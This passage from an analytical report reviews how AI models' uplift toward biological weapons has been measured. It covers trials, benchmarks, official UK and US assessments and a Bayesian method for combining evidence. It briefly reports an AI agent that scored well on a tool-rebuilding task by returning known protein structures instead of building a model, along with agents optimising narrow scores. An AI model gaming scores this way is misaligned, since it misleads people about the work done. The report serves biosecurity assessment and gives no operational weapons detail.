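| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 25.7 | 100.7% of the original's score | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 42.7 | 109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 72.9 | No clear success | $31.24 |

Each score measures only one function of a tool, so an agent that optimises for the score can beat the original without building a better tool. The molecule designer was scored on whether its molecules were chemically valid, and valid molecules are far easier to produce than useful ones.

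The agent may have succeeded partly by recalling details from its training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, and 17 of those 24 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three tools. Anyone can already download ProteinMPNN, so rebuilding it gives nobody new access. The result for the closed-source tool is more informative because its developer had never released the code.

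The failures on RFdiffusion3 are also hard to interpret. One agent scored well only by returning known protein structures instead of building a model to generate them. But the tool's official training code scored zero when the researchers ran it within the same 12-hour limit, so the agents may have failed because of the time limit rather than a lack of ability.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues' results therefore weaken the committee's assumption about expertise but barely affect its assumption about data, because the agents were given their training data ready-made. If the main barrier to designing a dangerous virus is that suitable data don't exist, an AI agent that can do the programming doesn't remove that barrier.

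SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists who could also program. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. NTI, a US security nonprofit, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in the spring review of its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). It also found that coding agents make computational biology more accessible.

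The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological design tools may have capabilities together that are not apparent when testers evaluate either one alone. If they do, the UK and US assessments will miss those capabilities, because the work is divided between a committee that excludes chatbots and an institute that tests chatbots without the tools. *ReproBAIT* begins to address this problem, but no users took part in it, so it measures what agents can do rather than biological uplift.

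### Other US government work

An October 2024 presidential memorandum directed US agencies to test AI models for biological risks. According to the National Academies report, the US AI Safety Institute was to arrange voluntary tests of at least two leading models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. The Department of Energy was to set up a pilot project for classified tests, so some of the most relevant US evidence may never become public.

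The US institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and its UK counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of 2024. Both tests included biology. They measured how each model performed, and neither led to a general conclusion about uplift like the one the UK institute reached a year later.

The Department of Homeland Security also reported in 2024 on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It warned that AI could, over time, change how accessible such attacks are and how likely they are to succeed. This warning is not an estimate of how much difference AI makes now.

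The most recent overview for US legislators is *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress on policy options and does not test AI models. The brief mentions that AI may "uplift" a person's knowledge or skills but cites no benchmarks or uplift trials, although Active Site's results had been public for about nine months.

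The brief's only evidence about how people have used AI models is Anthropic's September 2026 report of misuse by working scientists. Those cases don't show how much AI helped, so a legislator who relied on the brief would learn that a concern exists but not what anyone has measured.

The brief also conflates the two questions that the UK and US assessments kept separate. It raises the possibility that AI improves people's skills, then responds that AI-generated biological designs may not work. That caveat applies to new designs, not to whether a chatbot can help someone follow a procedure that scientists already know works.

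The distinction matters for decisions about restricting AI models, which depend on how much uplift each kind of AI provides. The case for checks on physical materials doesn't depend on this, because they could be useful whichever kind an attacker used. The brief describes one such check, a White House policy of 5 November that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not on AI developers.

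### The assessments compared

The table includes the International AI Safety Report for comparison. "Rule for combining" means a stated method for drawing the conclusion from the separate pieces of evidence.

| Body and date | Actor considered | Stage | Evidence streams used | Conclusion | Stated confidence | Stated rule for combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Mainly novices | Planning to laboratory work | Benchmarks, written trials, developer reports | Capabilities have improved; evidence of uplift is "mixed" | "Substantial uncertainty" | None |
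| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Mainly non-experts | Design, protocols, troubleshooting | Benchmarks, a written trial, unpublished laboratory studies, red-teaming of safeguards | Some barriers "are eroding" | An interval for the written trial; none overall | None |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Users with some expertise | Mainly design | None of the four; scientific literature and expert briefings | Tools can design toxins but not new pandemic agents | Categorical, as of 2025 | None; a four-factor framework and if-then triggers for reassessment |
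| Congressional Research Service, November 2026 | Not specified | Mainly design | One developer report | AI brings benefits and possible risks | "Uncertainties", undefined | None |

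## A step-by-step method for combining the four kinds of evidence

None of the official assessments states a rule for getting from its evidence to its conclusion. An assessor could build one in seven steps, using tools that statisticians and safety engineers already have:

1. Split the question by actor, stage of the work and date of the AI model.
2. Place each study in the cell (the combination of actor, stage and date) that it tests.
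3. Rate the study's directness, precision and bias.
4. State the assumption that carries the result from the harmless task to the dangerous one.
5. Combine the results within each cell, then across the stages.
6. Vary the assumptions to see which ones the answer depends on.
7. Report a conclusion, a confidence level and what would change it.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a related procedure for AI risks in general, from choosing scenarios to simulating the total risk. They developed it on cyber attacks, which are frequent and leave records. Biological attacks are so rare that an assessor has to rely on experiments instead. Those experiments measure very different things, so sorting them is a bigger part of the assessment.

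### Sorting the studies

The table shows where the main controlled trials belong if we divide an attacker's work into three broad stages.

| Actor | Planning and written protocols | Laboratory work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | UK AI Security Institute; Zhang and colleagues (2025 models) | Los Alamos pilot (OpenAI's o1); Hong and colleagues (2025 models) | None |
| People with some biology training | OpenAI's students (GPT-4); Gupta and colleagues (pre-release Amazon model) | None | None |
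| PhD-level biologists | OpenAI's experts (GPT-4); Anthropic's virology trials (2025 and 2026 models) | None with a control group | None |

Five of the nine boxes are empty. Participants in the Amazon trial were asked for plans that covered a whole attack, but the trial stays in the first column because a written plan for a later stage doesn't show that anyone could carry it out. Dividing the boxes by model date would leave even more empty.

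Sorting also removes some apparent conflicts. A written trial that finds an effect and a laboratory trial that finds none go in different cells, and both can be right, because AI may help novices write a good protocol without helping many of them complete it.

Benchmarks don't involve a human user, so they don't belong in any row of the table. They are best used to help apply a trial result from one model to the next. Most red-teaming has no control group, so it doesn't belong in the table either, but it can show which kinds of help a model can give.

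A developer's safety decision doesn't go in a cell either, because the tests behind it are already in the table. Listing each test once, instead of listing documents, avoids most of the double counting that happens when documents share sources.

### Rating each study

Directness is how closely a study's participants, task and model match the question. Precision is how narrow a range of effects the data allow. Bias is any feature of the design that pushes the result in one direction.

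| Evidence | Directness | Precision | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | High for novices' hands-on work | Low, with nine successes in total | Understates what newer models can add |
| UK institute's protocol trial | Medium, because the outcome is a document | High | Hard to judge from the published details |
| Amazon's planning trial | Medium, because experts judged plans nobody carried out | Medium | Extra time favoured AI; the strict pass mark favoured a negative finding |
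| Virology Capabilities Test | Low, because no user takes part | High | Leaked answers raise scores and refusals lower them |

Other fields grade evidence in a similar way. Medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which initially rates randomised trials as high-certainty evidence, then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision and indirectness. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades findings by the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Righetti uses IPCC-style labels in his account of bioterrorism. For example, he gives the claim that laboratory work is a hard step for an attacker the labels "medium agreement" and "limited evidence".

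These labels are quick to apply, and a large committee can agree on them. They also don't make a guess look like a measurement. But they come with no rule for combining grades, so two people could grade every study the same way and still disagree about the conclusion. The labels work well for the third step but can't replace the fifth.

An assessor can also turn a study's grade into a weight between 0 and 1. One simple way to apply the weight is to raise the study's likelihood ratio (how much more probable its result is under one hypothesis than under another) to that power. With a weight of 0.5, a ratio of 4 becomes 2, roughly as if the study had half as many participants. A weight of 0 turns any ratio into 1, so the study has no effect on the conclusion. The weights are judgements, but other people can see them and try different ones.

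### From the harmless task to the dangerous one

Before using a trial's result to judge weapons risk, the assessor has to write down why the result should carry over. For Active Site's trial, the assumption might be that AI changes a novice's chance of producing a dangerous virus by about the same factor as it changed the chance of producing the harmless virus in the trial.

People can then argue about the assumption. It would overstate AI's help if models refuse dangerous requests that they would accept in harmless form, and understate it if the dangerous task has more steps that require troubleshooting, which models are good at.

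Parry and colleagues found that most of their forecasters thought success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make an influenza virus. That supports using the tasks to measure skill. It gives weaker support to the assumption about AI, because a chatbot could help more or less with the tasks than with making the virus, even if the tasks require the right skills.

### What the null laboratory result is worth

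To combine results within a cell, the assessor can use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose we knew only that the main result of Active Site's trial wasn't significant. The trial used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so if AI had no effect, a non-significant result would occur about 95% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which leaves a 64% chance of missing it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.64/0.95, or 0.67.

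| True effect of AI | Chance of a non-significant result | Likelihood ratio against no effect | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 2 | 64% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 27% | 0.28 | 22% |

After the null result, someone who had thought an odds ratio of 2 was as likely as no effect should still give it a 40% chance. The result is stronger evidence against an odds ratio of 3, but the same starting assumption would still leave it a chance of more than one in five.

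The counts are more informative than the label "not significant", because slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. For a doubling of the success rate, the published interval implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.34, and a calculation from the raw counts gives 0.39. A rounded ratio of 0.35 lowers even odds to 26%. (A doubling is a slightly larger effect than an odds ratio of 2, which explains a little of the difference from the table.) For a 30% improvement, the ratio is about 0.8, which lowers even odds only to 44%. The trial is therefore moderate evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence against a small benefit.

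Each of these percentages comes from comparing one effect size with no effect. A full analysis would spread the prior over many possible effect sizes, as Hong and colleagues did in their pooled model. The two-way comparison is cruder, but readers can check it with a calculator.

A statistically significant benefit would have been much more informative than the null result. With the same power, the likelihood ratio in favour of an odds ratio of 2 would have been 0.36/0.05, or about 7, which would raise a 50% probability to 88%.

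Counting null results without considering the studies' statistical power therefore gives them too much weight. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues observed that every study comparing AI with the internet had found a non-significant increase in risk. If two independent trials each had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and both missed that effect, the combined likelihood ratio would be 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45. A prior probability of 50% would fall to 31%, so treating the two results as conclusive would be badly overconfident.

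The assumption about the harmless task enters the calculation here. Suppose that, if AI does double success at the dangerous task, it has a 70% chance of also doubling success at the harmless one and a 30% chance of having no effect on it. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.55, and a starting probability of 50% falls to 35% instead of 26%. An assessor who makes this adjustment shouldn't also reduce the study's weight for the same weakness.

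### Where the starting odds come from

Critics of this kind of calculation object that the prior is arbitrary. The likelihood ratio of 0.35 would lower a reader's probability that AI doubles success from 10% to 4%, from 50% to 26%, or from 90% to 76%, so the same trial leaves one reader almost certain that AI doesn't double success and another fairly confident that it does.

This is a good reason to publish the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds. It doesn't justify avoiding priors, because people who weigh the evidence informally also have starting odds but don't state them.

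Forecasts made before a trial's results are known are a better source of priors than one assessor's intuition. We can't infer from the medians in Parry and colleagues' survey what probability the forecasters gave to a doubling, but the next survey could include that question.

Forecasts of the final risk are much less reliable. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the probability of a 2028 outbreak at between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something or moved towards the group.

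An earlier study shows how hard it is to forecast what a test result would mean. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers for 2028:

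| Scenario | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be far more dangerous than a high score on a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for the virus scenario. The difference may be noise, but even equal estimates would be strange. The experts may have treated the test score as a sign of broad AI progress, or struggled to keep their answers consistent across 13 scenarios.

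Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast implied that the risk should then have risen to 1.5%. But a survey by Parry and colleagues later that year again found a median of 0.3% for 2028. The comparison is loose because the second survey used a different panel and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. It still suggests that people revise their views less after an event happens than such forecasts imply.

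The study is more useful for comparing policies. Its experts thought two safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. That judgement depends little on whether the true baseline is 0.3% or 0.03%.

### Multiplying the stages

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so the second formula is a product:

**overall success = P(planning) × P(laboratory work, given planning) × P(everything else, given both)**

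Each probability applies only to people who have passed the earlier stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of would-be attackers produce a workable plan, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those complete everything else. The overall probability of success is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Suppose AI raises the planning figure to 70% and changes nothing else. The overall chance of success rises to 3.5 in 1,000, which is 3.5 times as high as before.

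That calculation assumes that the people who can plan only with AI's help are as good in the laboratory as the people who could plan without it. They may well be worse. If only 1% of the new planners succeed there, the share of all would-be attackers who get through both stages is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 1.5%, which is only 1.5 times the earlier 1%. The formula still holds, but the laboratory success rate among people with a workable plan has fallen from 5% to about 2.1%, so an assessor who still used 5% would overestimate the increase.

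The example also shows why the hardest stages matter most. Planning starts at a 20% chance of success, so perfecting it could raise overall success by a factor of five. Laboratory work starts at 5%, so perfecting it could raise overall success by a factor of 20. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that large gains in planning may not substantially raise overall success while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This is true of the absolute number of successes, but if overall success is strictly the product of the stage probabilities, tripling one of them triples the total however small the others are. Assessors who report "little added risk" therefore need to state whether they mean the absolute or the relative increase.

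Anterola and colleagues also point out that a stage may have several routes through it, so an attacker who fails on one can still succeed on another. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting through is 1 minus the product of the chances of failing on each route. For two routes that succeed 10% and 20% of the time, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If the same lack of skill causes failure on both routes, the true figure is closer to 20%.

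The 10% for "everything else" cancels out of both ratios, the 3.5 and the 1.5, as long as AI doesn't affect those stages and the new planners are no worse at them. An assessor can therefore estimate the relative change without knowing how hard the least-studied stages are, but needs all the figures to estimate how many attacks would succeed.

Real risk also includes accidents and people who need no help from AI. That may be why the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study thought a tenfold increase in novices' laboratory success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the risk of an outbreak only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

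When the stages affect one another in many ways, an assessor can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how each probability depends on others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the simpler scenario method, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. A network makes dependence explicit and can take in new benchmark or red-teaming results, but it needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on five others requires 32 probabilities, and experts struggle to estimate even a few well. Because most of the cells are empty for biological uplift, three or four broad stages are probably as much detail as the evidence can support.

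### Varying the assumptions

The sixth step replaces each single figure with a range. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, AI changes success at completing all three core tasks by an estimated factor of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The table applies that range to the invented example, in which AI has already raised planning success to 70%.

| AI's effect on laboratory success | Overall increase if new planners are equally able | Overall increase if new planners succeed 1% of the time without AI's laboratory help |
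|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2.4 times | 1.0 times |
| None | 3.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.32 | 4.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 2.35 | 8.2 times | 3.5 times |

The estimate ranges from no change to an eightfold increase. Uncertainty about the laboratory effect changes the estimate by a factor of 3.4, and uncertainty about the new planners changes it by a factor of 2.3. In this example, a better laboratory trial would therefore narrow the range more than a study of who the new planners are.

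A table becomes unwieldy with more than two or three uncertain figures. Murray and colleagues instead ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each figure, then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and records the results. The experts revise their estimates through a version of the Delphi method, a structured process for collecting and comparing judgements. Murray and colleagues also explore using AI models as extra estimators after checking the models against human experts. That would be awkward here because the models would be helping to assess the danger of similar models.

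The most serious objection is false precision, since a simulation can produce a result such as 3.47 from guessed inputs. Righetti notes that experts have long disputed whether to use such methods for terrorism at all, and that two similar models of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, led to very different conclusions. He cites recommendations to keep models simple and combine their results with qualitative judgement.

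Past attacks can't settle the matter either. Anterola and colleagues observe that nobody can test a model of biological attacks against outcomes that have never occurred. Murray and colleagues think the lack of attacks helps set an upper bound on their probability, but the bound is very loose. Fifty years without a certain kind of attack would be compatible with an annual probability of almost 6%, which is about 40 times Righetti's baseline estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

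Estimates of the absolute probability of an attack therefore deserve very little trust. Estimates of how much AI multiplies that probability seem more reliable. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, compared with his 0.15% to 1.0%. The levels differ, but AI multiplies the risk by about six in their estimates and about seven in his. The reviewers had read his report first, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the ratio is right.

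Avoiding numbers also has a drawback. Murray and colleagues argue that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers, so the people who use them learn less from their mistakes. A rough number with a range that reflects the uncertainty is better than either a precise number or an undefined word. If the range is too wide to support any decision, the assessor can report that.

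Anterola and colleagues derived an illustrative numerical threshold for cyber attacks but declined to set one for biology. They found no biological test that covers the whole chain, has been accepted by several organisations and still leaves models room to improve. They also found no published set of stage-by-stage expert estimates that companies had agreed on.

### Pass-or-fail rules

Gupta and colleagues take a different approach in their threshold exceedance framework, which they tried on Amazon's model. They first define who may take part and limit the attacks considered to those intended to cause at least 100 casualties. They then set four tests, and the model counts as providing uplift only if it passes all of them.

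| Test | Requirement | Biology result |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | Not met |
| Expert-level teaching | Experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert level | Met (19%) |
| Practical scientific instruction | Present in more than 70% of AI-assisted plans | Met (96%) |
| Reliability | Estimated chance of at least 26% for delivery and 4% for mass casualties | Not met (7% and 2.6%) |

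The reliability figures come from 89 past biological plots in a historical database. In 23 of them (26%), someone used a biological agent. None caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based the second figure on the four that caused at least ten casualties.

Writing such rules before the results arrive makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome finding and lets outsiders check the decision. The framework also defines the actor and the task more carefully than most trials do, so its results are easy to place in a cell.

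But small choices can decide the outcome. For the chance of mass casualties, the framework uses the technical experts' estimate because it was lower than the operational experts'. The average of the two, about 11%, would have been well above the 4% requirement. Using the lower estimate didn't change the overall finding, because biology failed the material uplift test and neither panel's estimate for delivery reached 26%, but it could change the finding for another model.

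Requiring a trial to pass several tests at once also makes real effects easier to miss. If a trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit for new plans and an independent 80% chance of detecting one for revised plans, it would detect both only 64% of the time.

An official assessment usually doesn't need the yes-or-no verdict that a company needs when deciding whether to add safeguards, and it loses information by adopting one. The framework also covers only a single trial, so it can't account for a laboratory result or a benchmark trend. An assessor could use the framework's measurements in the third and fifth steps without using its verdict.

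Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule that would come closer to combining the evidence. It would apply when simulations of the whole chain show success rising by more than a preset factor, such as 2, with most of the increase coming from the hardest stages. Gains in planning alone would not be enough. They regard the rule as a target for future work because the estimates it needs don't exist yet.

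### Reporting the answer

A useful conclusion gives both a probability and a level of confidence. Someone may give a claim a 50% chance because a lot of good evidence points both ways, or because they know almost nothing. In the second case, one new study could change the figure a lot, which readers should know when making plans.

For the laboratory example, an assessor might report: "For novices using mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, we think it is about three times as likely that the models had no effect on laboratory success as that they doubled it, if we started by considering the two equally likely. Our confidence is low because the estimate depends on nine successes in one trial."

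The assessor would then list the results that could change the estimate. Suppose a larger trial of the same models had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. A null result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 and would lower a 50% estimate to 17%. A significant benefit in a trial of current models would be strong evidence of uplift, but the assessor would put it in a new cell because the models are different.

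Conclusions about AI go out of date quickly, and null results do so faster than positive ones. If a 2025 model helped novices, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably would too, but a 2025 model's failure to help is weak evidence about a 2026 model. An assessor can therefore give old null results less weight each time a major model appears, while leaving the weight of positive results mostly unchanged.

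In his essay for METR, Righetti accepts some delay between laboratory trials, but only if developers can still correct a mistake, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model they host. An assessor should therefore be less willing to rely on an old null result for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model once its weights are released.

The last difficulty is that a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. Murray and colleagues want risk models to reveal the bottlenecks in each pathway so that defenders can focus on them, but the same information would show an attacker which problems to solve first. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different levels of detail. The public version could use broad stages and give the number of participants, the number who succeeded, the likelihood ratios and the assumptions.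 Reviewers with security clearance could check the tasks and the finer stages. The public would have to take some inputs on trust but could still see how they led to the conclusion.

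## Which published conclusions would change

The trials provide strong evidence for only one combination of actor and stage, novices doing written work. Given this limit, two of the five conclusions examined here need to change, one becomes more precise, and two still hold but establish less than readers might assume.

### The completed grid

In the table, "strong" means that at least one controlled trial measured the effect of AI fairly precisely. "Weak" means that the trials are consistent with a wide range of effects, and "empty" means that no published trial appears to have compared people with and without AI. "Everything else" includes acquiring materials, producing enough of the agent and delivering it.

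| Actor | Planning and written protocols | Design of new agents | Laboratory work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Strong: large benefit from 2025 models | Empty | Weak: no large benefit from 2025 models, perhaps a modest one | Empty |
| People with some biology training | Weak: little or no benefit from GPT-4 or a pre-release Amazon model | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| PhD-level biologists | Weak: probably a benefit from 2025 and 2026 models | Empty | Empty | Empty |
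| State weapons programmes | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Twelve of the 16 cells are empty. Even in the strong cell, the evidence covers only part of the heading, because it concerns answering questions and writing protocols, not planning a whole attack.

The judgment for the novice laboratory cell is close. The trial by Hong and colleagues makes a ten-point rise in the success rate unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The ten-person pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* adds very little evidence.

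An empty cell isn't evidence that AI makes no difference. In Anthropic's five biological misuse cases, for example, trained scientists used Claude for worrying research. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in those cases, so they provide little evidence of what its strongest models would add. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the cases belong in the row for state weapons programmes.

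### "Substantially more" help than the internet

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that studies and benchmarks suggested AI could provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", though larger studies would have to confirm it. Only one of their sources, Anthropic's small trial of Opus 4, had measured such a benefit.

Even without later evidence, the method would have produced the narrower claim that, in one small trial, people using a 2025 model wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial covered only one of the stages that "weapons development" includes.

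The larger studies have since arrived. The UK AI Security Institute's trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues both found large benefits for written work, and in the latter, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Active Site's trial found no comparable benefit in the laboratory. With all of this included, the sentence would read:

> AI models available in 2025 gave novices much more help than the internet alone with answering biology questions and writing protocols. In an eight-week laboratory trial, similar models probably raised the share of novices who completed the work by less than ten percentage points, if at all.

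This conclusion changes because a reader of the original would reasonably infer that AI makes a person substantially more likely to succeed in making a weapon, which no trial has shown. The first half of the new sentence is stated more confidently than the original because it no longer needs the caveat about larger studies.

### What is left of "mixed"

The same report called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", based on three trials that all belong in the planning column. The two that found little or no benefit tested models from 2023, and the one that found a large benefit tested a model from 2025, so most of the conflict disappears once the trials are sorted by date.

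The studies' dates may not fully explain their different results, because RAND's teams used models with safeguards, while Anthropic removed the safeguards. OpenAI's trial could detect only very large effects, so its result doesn't conflict with a later finding of substantial help.

One real conflict remains, between Anthropic's 2025 trial and Amazon's 2026 trial. Participants in both were asked to plan how to carry out or prepare an attack, but the trials reached different conclusions. They differed in size, model and standard of proof, and the published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

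Trials of 2023 models found little or no benefit for written work, but trials of 2025 models found large benefits for answering questions and writing protocols. Results on planning a whole attack still conflict, and the evidence on laboratory work comes mainly from one trial.

This changes the conclusion, because "mixed" suggests that researchers have tested the same thing and disagreed, which is true only of planning a whole attack. The new version also shows which trials to run next.

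### Eroding barriers

The UK AI Security Institute concluded that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". For protocol writing, this conclusion has the best support of any claim discussed here, from the institute's own controlled trial.

For laboratory work, outsiders cannot check the claim until the institute publishes its novice studies, and the only large published trial found no clear benefit.

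Even small studies could settle the matter if the institute published the counts. If, hypothetically, 12 of 20 novices succeeded with AI and 4 of 20 without it, the risk ratio would be 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 7.7. That result would support the laboratory half of the claim. If 10 of the 20 without AI had succeeded instead, the ratio would be 1.2, and the interval would be consistent with AI either helping or hindering novices.

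> By late 2025, AI had made it much easier for people without training to write a feasible virology protocol. Published evidence does not show whether it had made them much better at laboratory work.

The conclusion becomes more precise. The institute's original wasn't wrong, because "some" allowed for barriers that remained. But a minister deciding whether to fund laboratory security or the screening of requests to chatbots needs to know which barriers are eroding.

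### Limits on design tools

In March 2025 the National Academies committee found that no available biological tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo", meaning from scratch. No trial in the grid supports or contradicts this, because the design column is empty. The finding rests on the committee's technical judgement of what the tools can do. That is a reasonable basis, because if a tool can't do something at all, no trial is needed to show that it doesn't help people do it.

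The main problem with the published conclusions is their age. The researchers who made the AI-designed bacteriophage started from a natural template, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as a "significantly modified virus from scratch", which could give the impression that AI has already passed the committee's limit.

The way people use the tools has changed more than the underlying biology. Righetti and colleagues point out that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. The tools are also widely available. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source.

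As of early 2025, no biological design tool could produce a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, mainly because the necessary data did not exist. AI has since designed working viruses that infect bacteria, and AI agents have made design tools easier to use, so this finding should be reassessed. The finding does not address whether chatbots help people make known agents.

The committee's conclusion still holds for the question the committee asked. The UK institute's finding answers a different question, so an assessor shouldn't treat the two as conflicting or average them into a judgement of "moderate" risk.

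### "Could not rule out"

Developers said in 2025 that they had added safeguards because they "could not rule out" that their models would give novices serious help. Anthropic called its own step "a precautionary decision". The tests behind such decisions are already included, either in the grid or in the assessment of how far older trials apply to newer models.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that their models would seriously help novices develop biological weapons. Their decision is not further evidence that the models provide such help, because it was based on tests that this assessment already includes.

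The developers' conclusion stands, but an official assessment should move it from the evidence for the risk to the discussion of what companies have done about the risk.

Developers' wording has since become much stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, which it explained as capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. A month later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold for known weapons.

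These claims are better evidence than "could not rule out", because a company needs some positive result before it can honestly say that its model helps, but they are still judgements. To show that people couldn't find the same capabilities elsewhere, Anthropic would have to compare its model with the alternatives, including other companies' models, and it doesn't appear to have published such a trial.

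The tests behind the newer decisions can also be small. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement on whether Mythos 5.1 could help create novel weapons depends mostly on tests with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. An assessor would do better to ask for those experts' scores than to record the company's verdict.

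### Changing the assumptions

The five rewritten conclusions would be of little use if a reasonable change in the assumptions overturned them. The most disputed assumption is how much tacit knowledge matters. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, better protocols should soon lead to better laboratory results, and the written trials deserve a lot of weight. If manual skill and judgement are the main obstacles, the written trials are weak evidence of how people would perform in the laboratory.

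Suppose that the written trials, at full weight, make it four times as likely that 2025 models doubled novices' laboratory success as that they had no effect. That figure is invented. Active Site's result favours no effect, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. Starting from even odds:

| Importance of tacit knowledge | Weight of written trials | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that AI doubled success |
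|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Great | 0 | 0.35 | 26% |

A doubling of novices' success becomes more likely than not once the written trials get more than about three-quarters of their full weight. Anyone who says without qualification that AI did or didn't double it is therefore mostly expressing a view about tacit knowledge. The rewritten conclusion avoids this problem because it excludes only a rise of ten percentage points or more, and doubling the control group's 6.6% would add less than seven.

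The other test is to assume that 2026 models double the laboratory effect. For the three core tasks, the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues would rise from 1.32 to 2.64, and the success rate with AI would be about 17%. The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a far lower rate, 7%, from a repeat of the trial in 2026, and half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%.

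But those forecasts came before the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which implies that good advice might have roughly doubled the number of AI users who completed the cloning task. If the extra people had then done as well as the others at producing virus, the number who completed the whole sequence would also have roughly doubled. This is an upper estimate, and the assumption behind it is optimistic about AI but not absurd. A repeat of Active Site's trial at the same size would have about a 73% chance of detecting an effect this large.

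| Rewritten conclusion | If tacit knowledge matters little | If tacit knowledge matters a lot | If 2026 models double the laboratory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More help than the internet | Survives | Survives | Survives for 2025 models; 2026 models need a separate sentence |
| "Mixed" evidence | Survives | Survives | Survives, with another difference by model date |
| Eroding barriers | Survives; a laboratory benefit becomes more plausible | Survives, but better protocols matter less | The sentence on laboratory work needs replacing |
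| Limits on design tools | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| "Could not rule out" | Survives | Survives | Survives |

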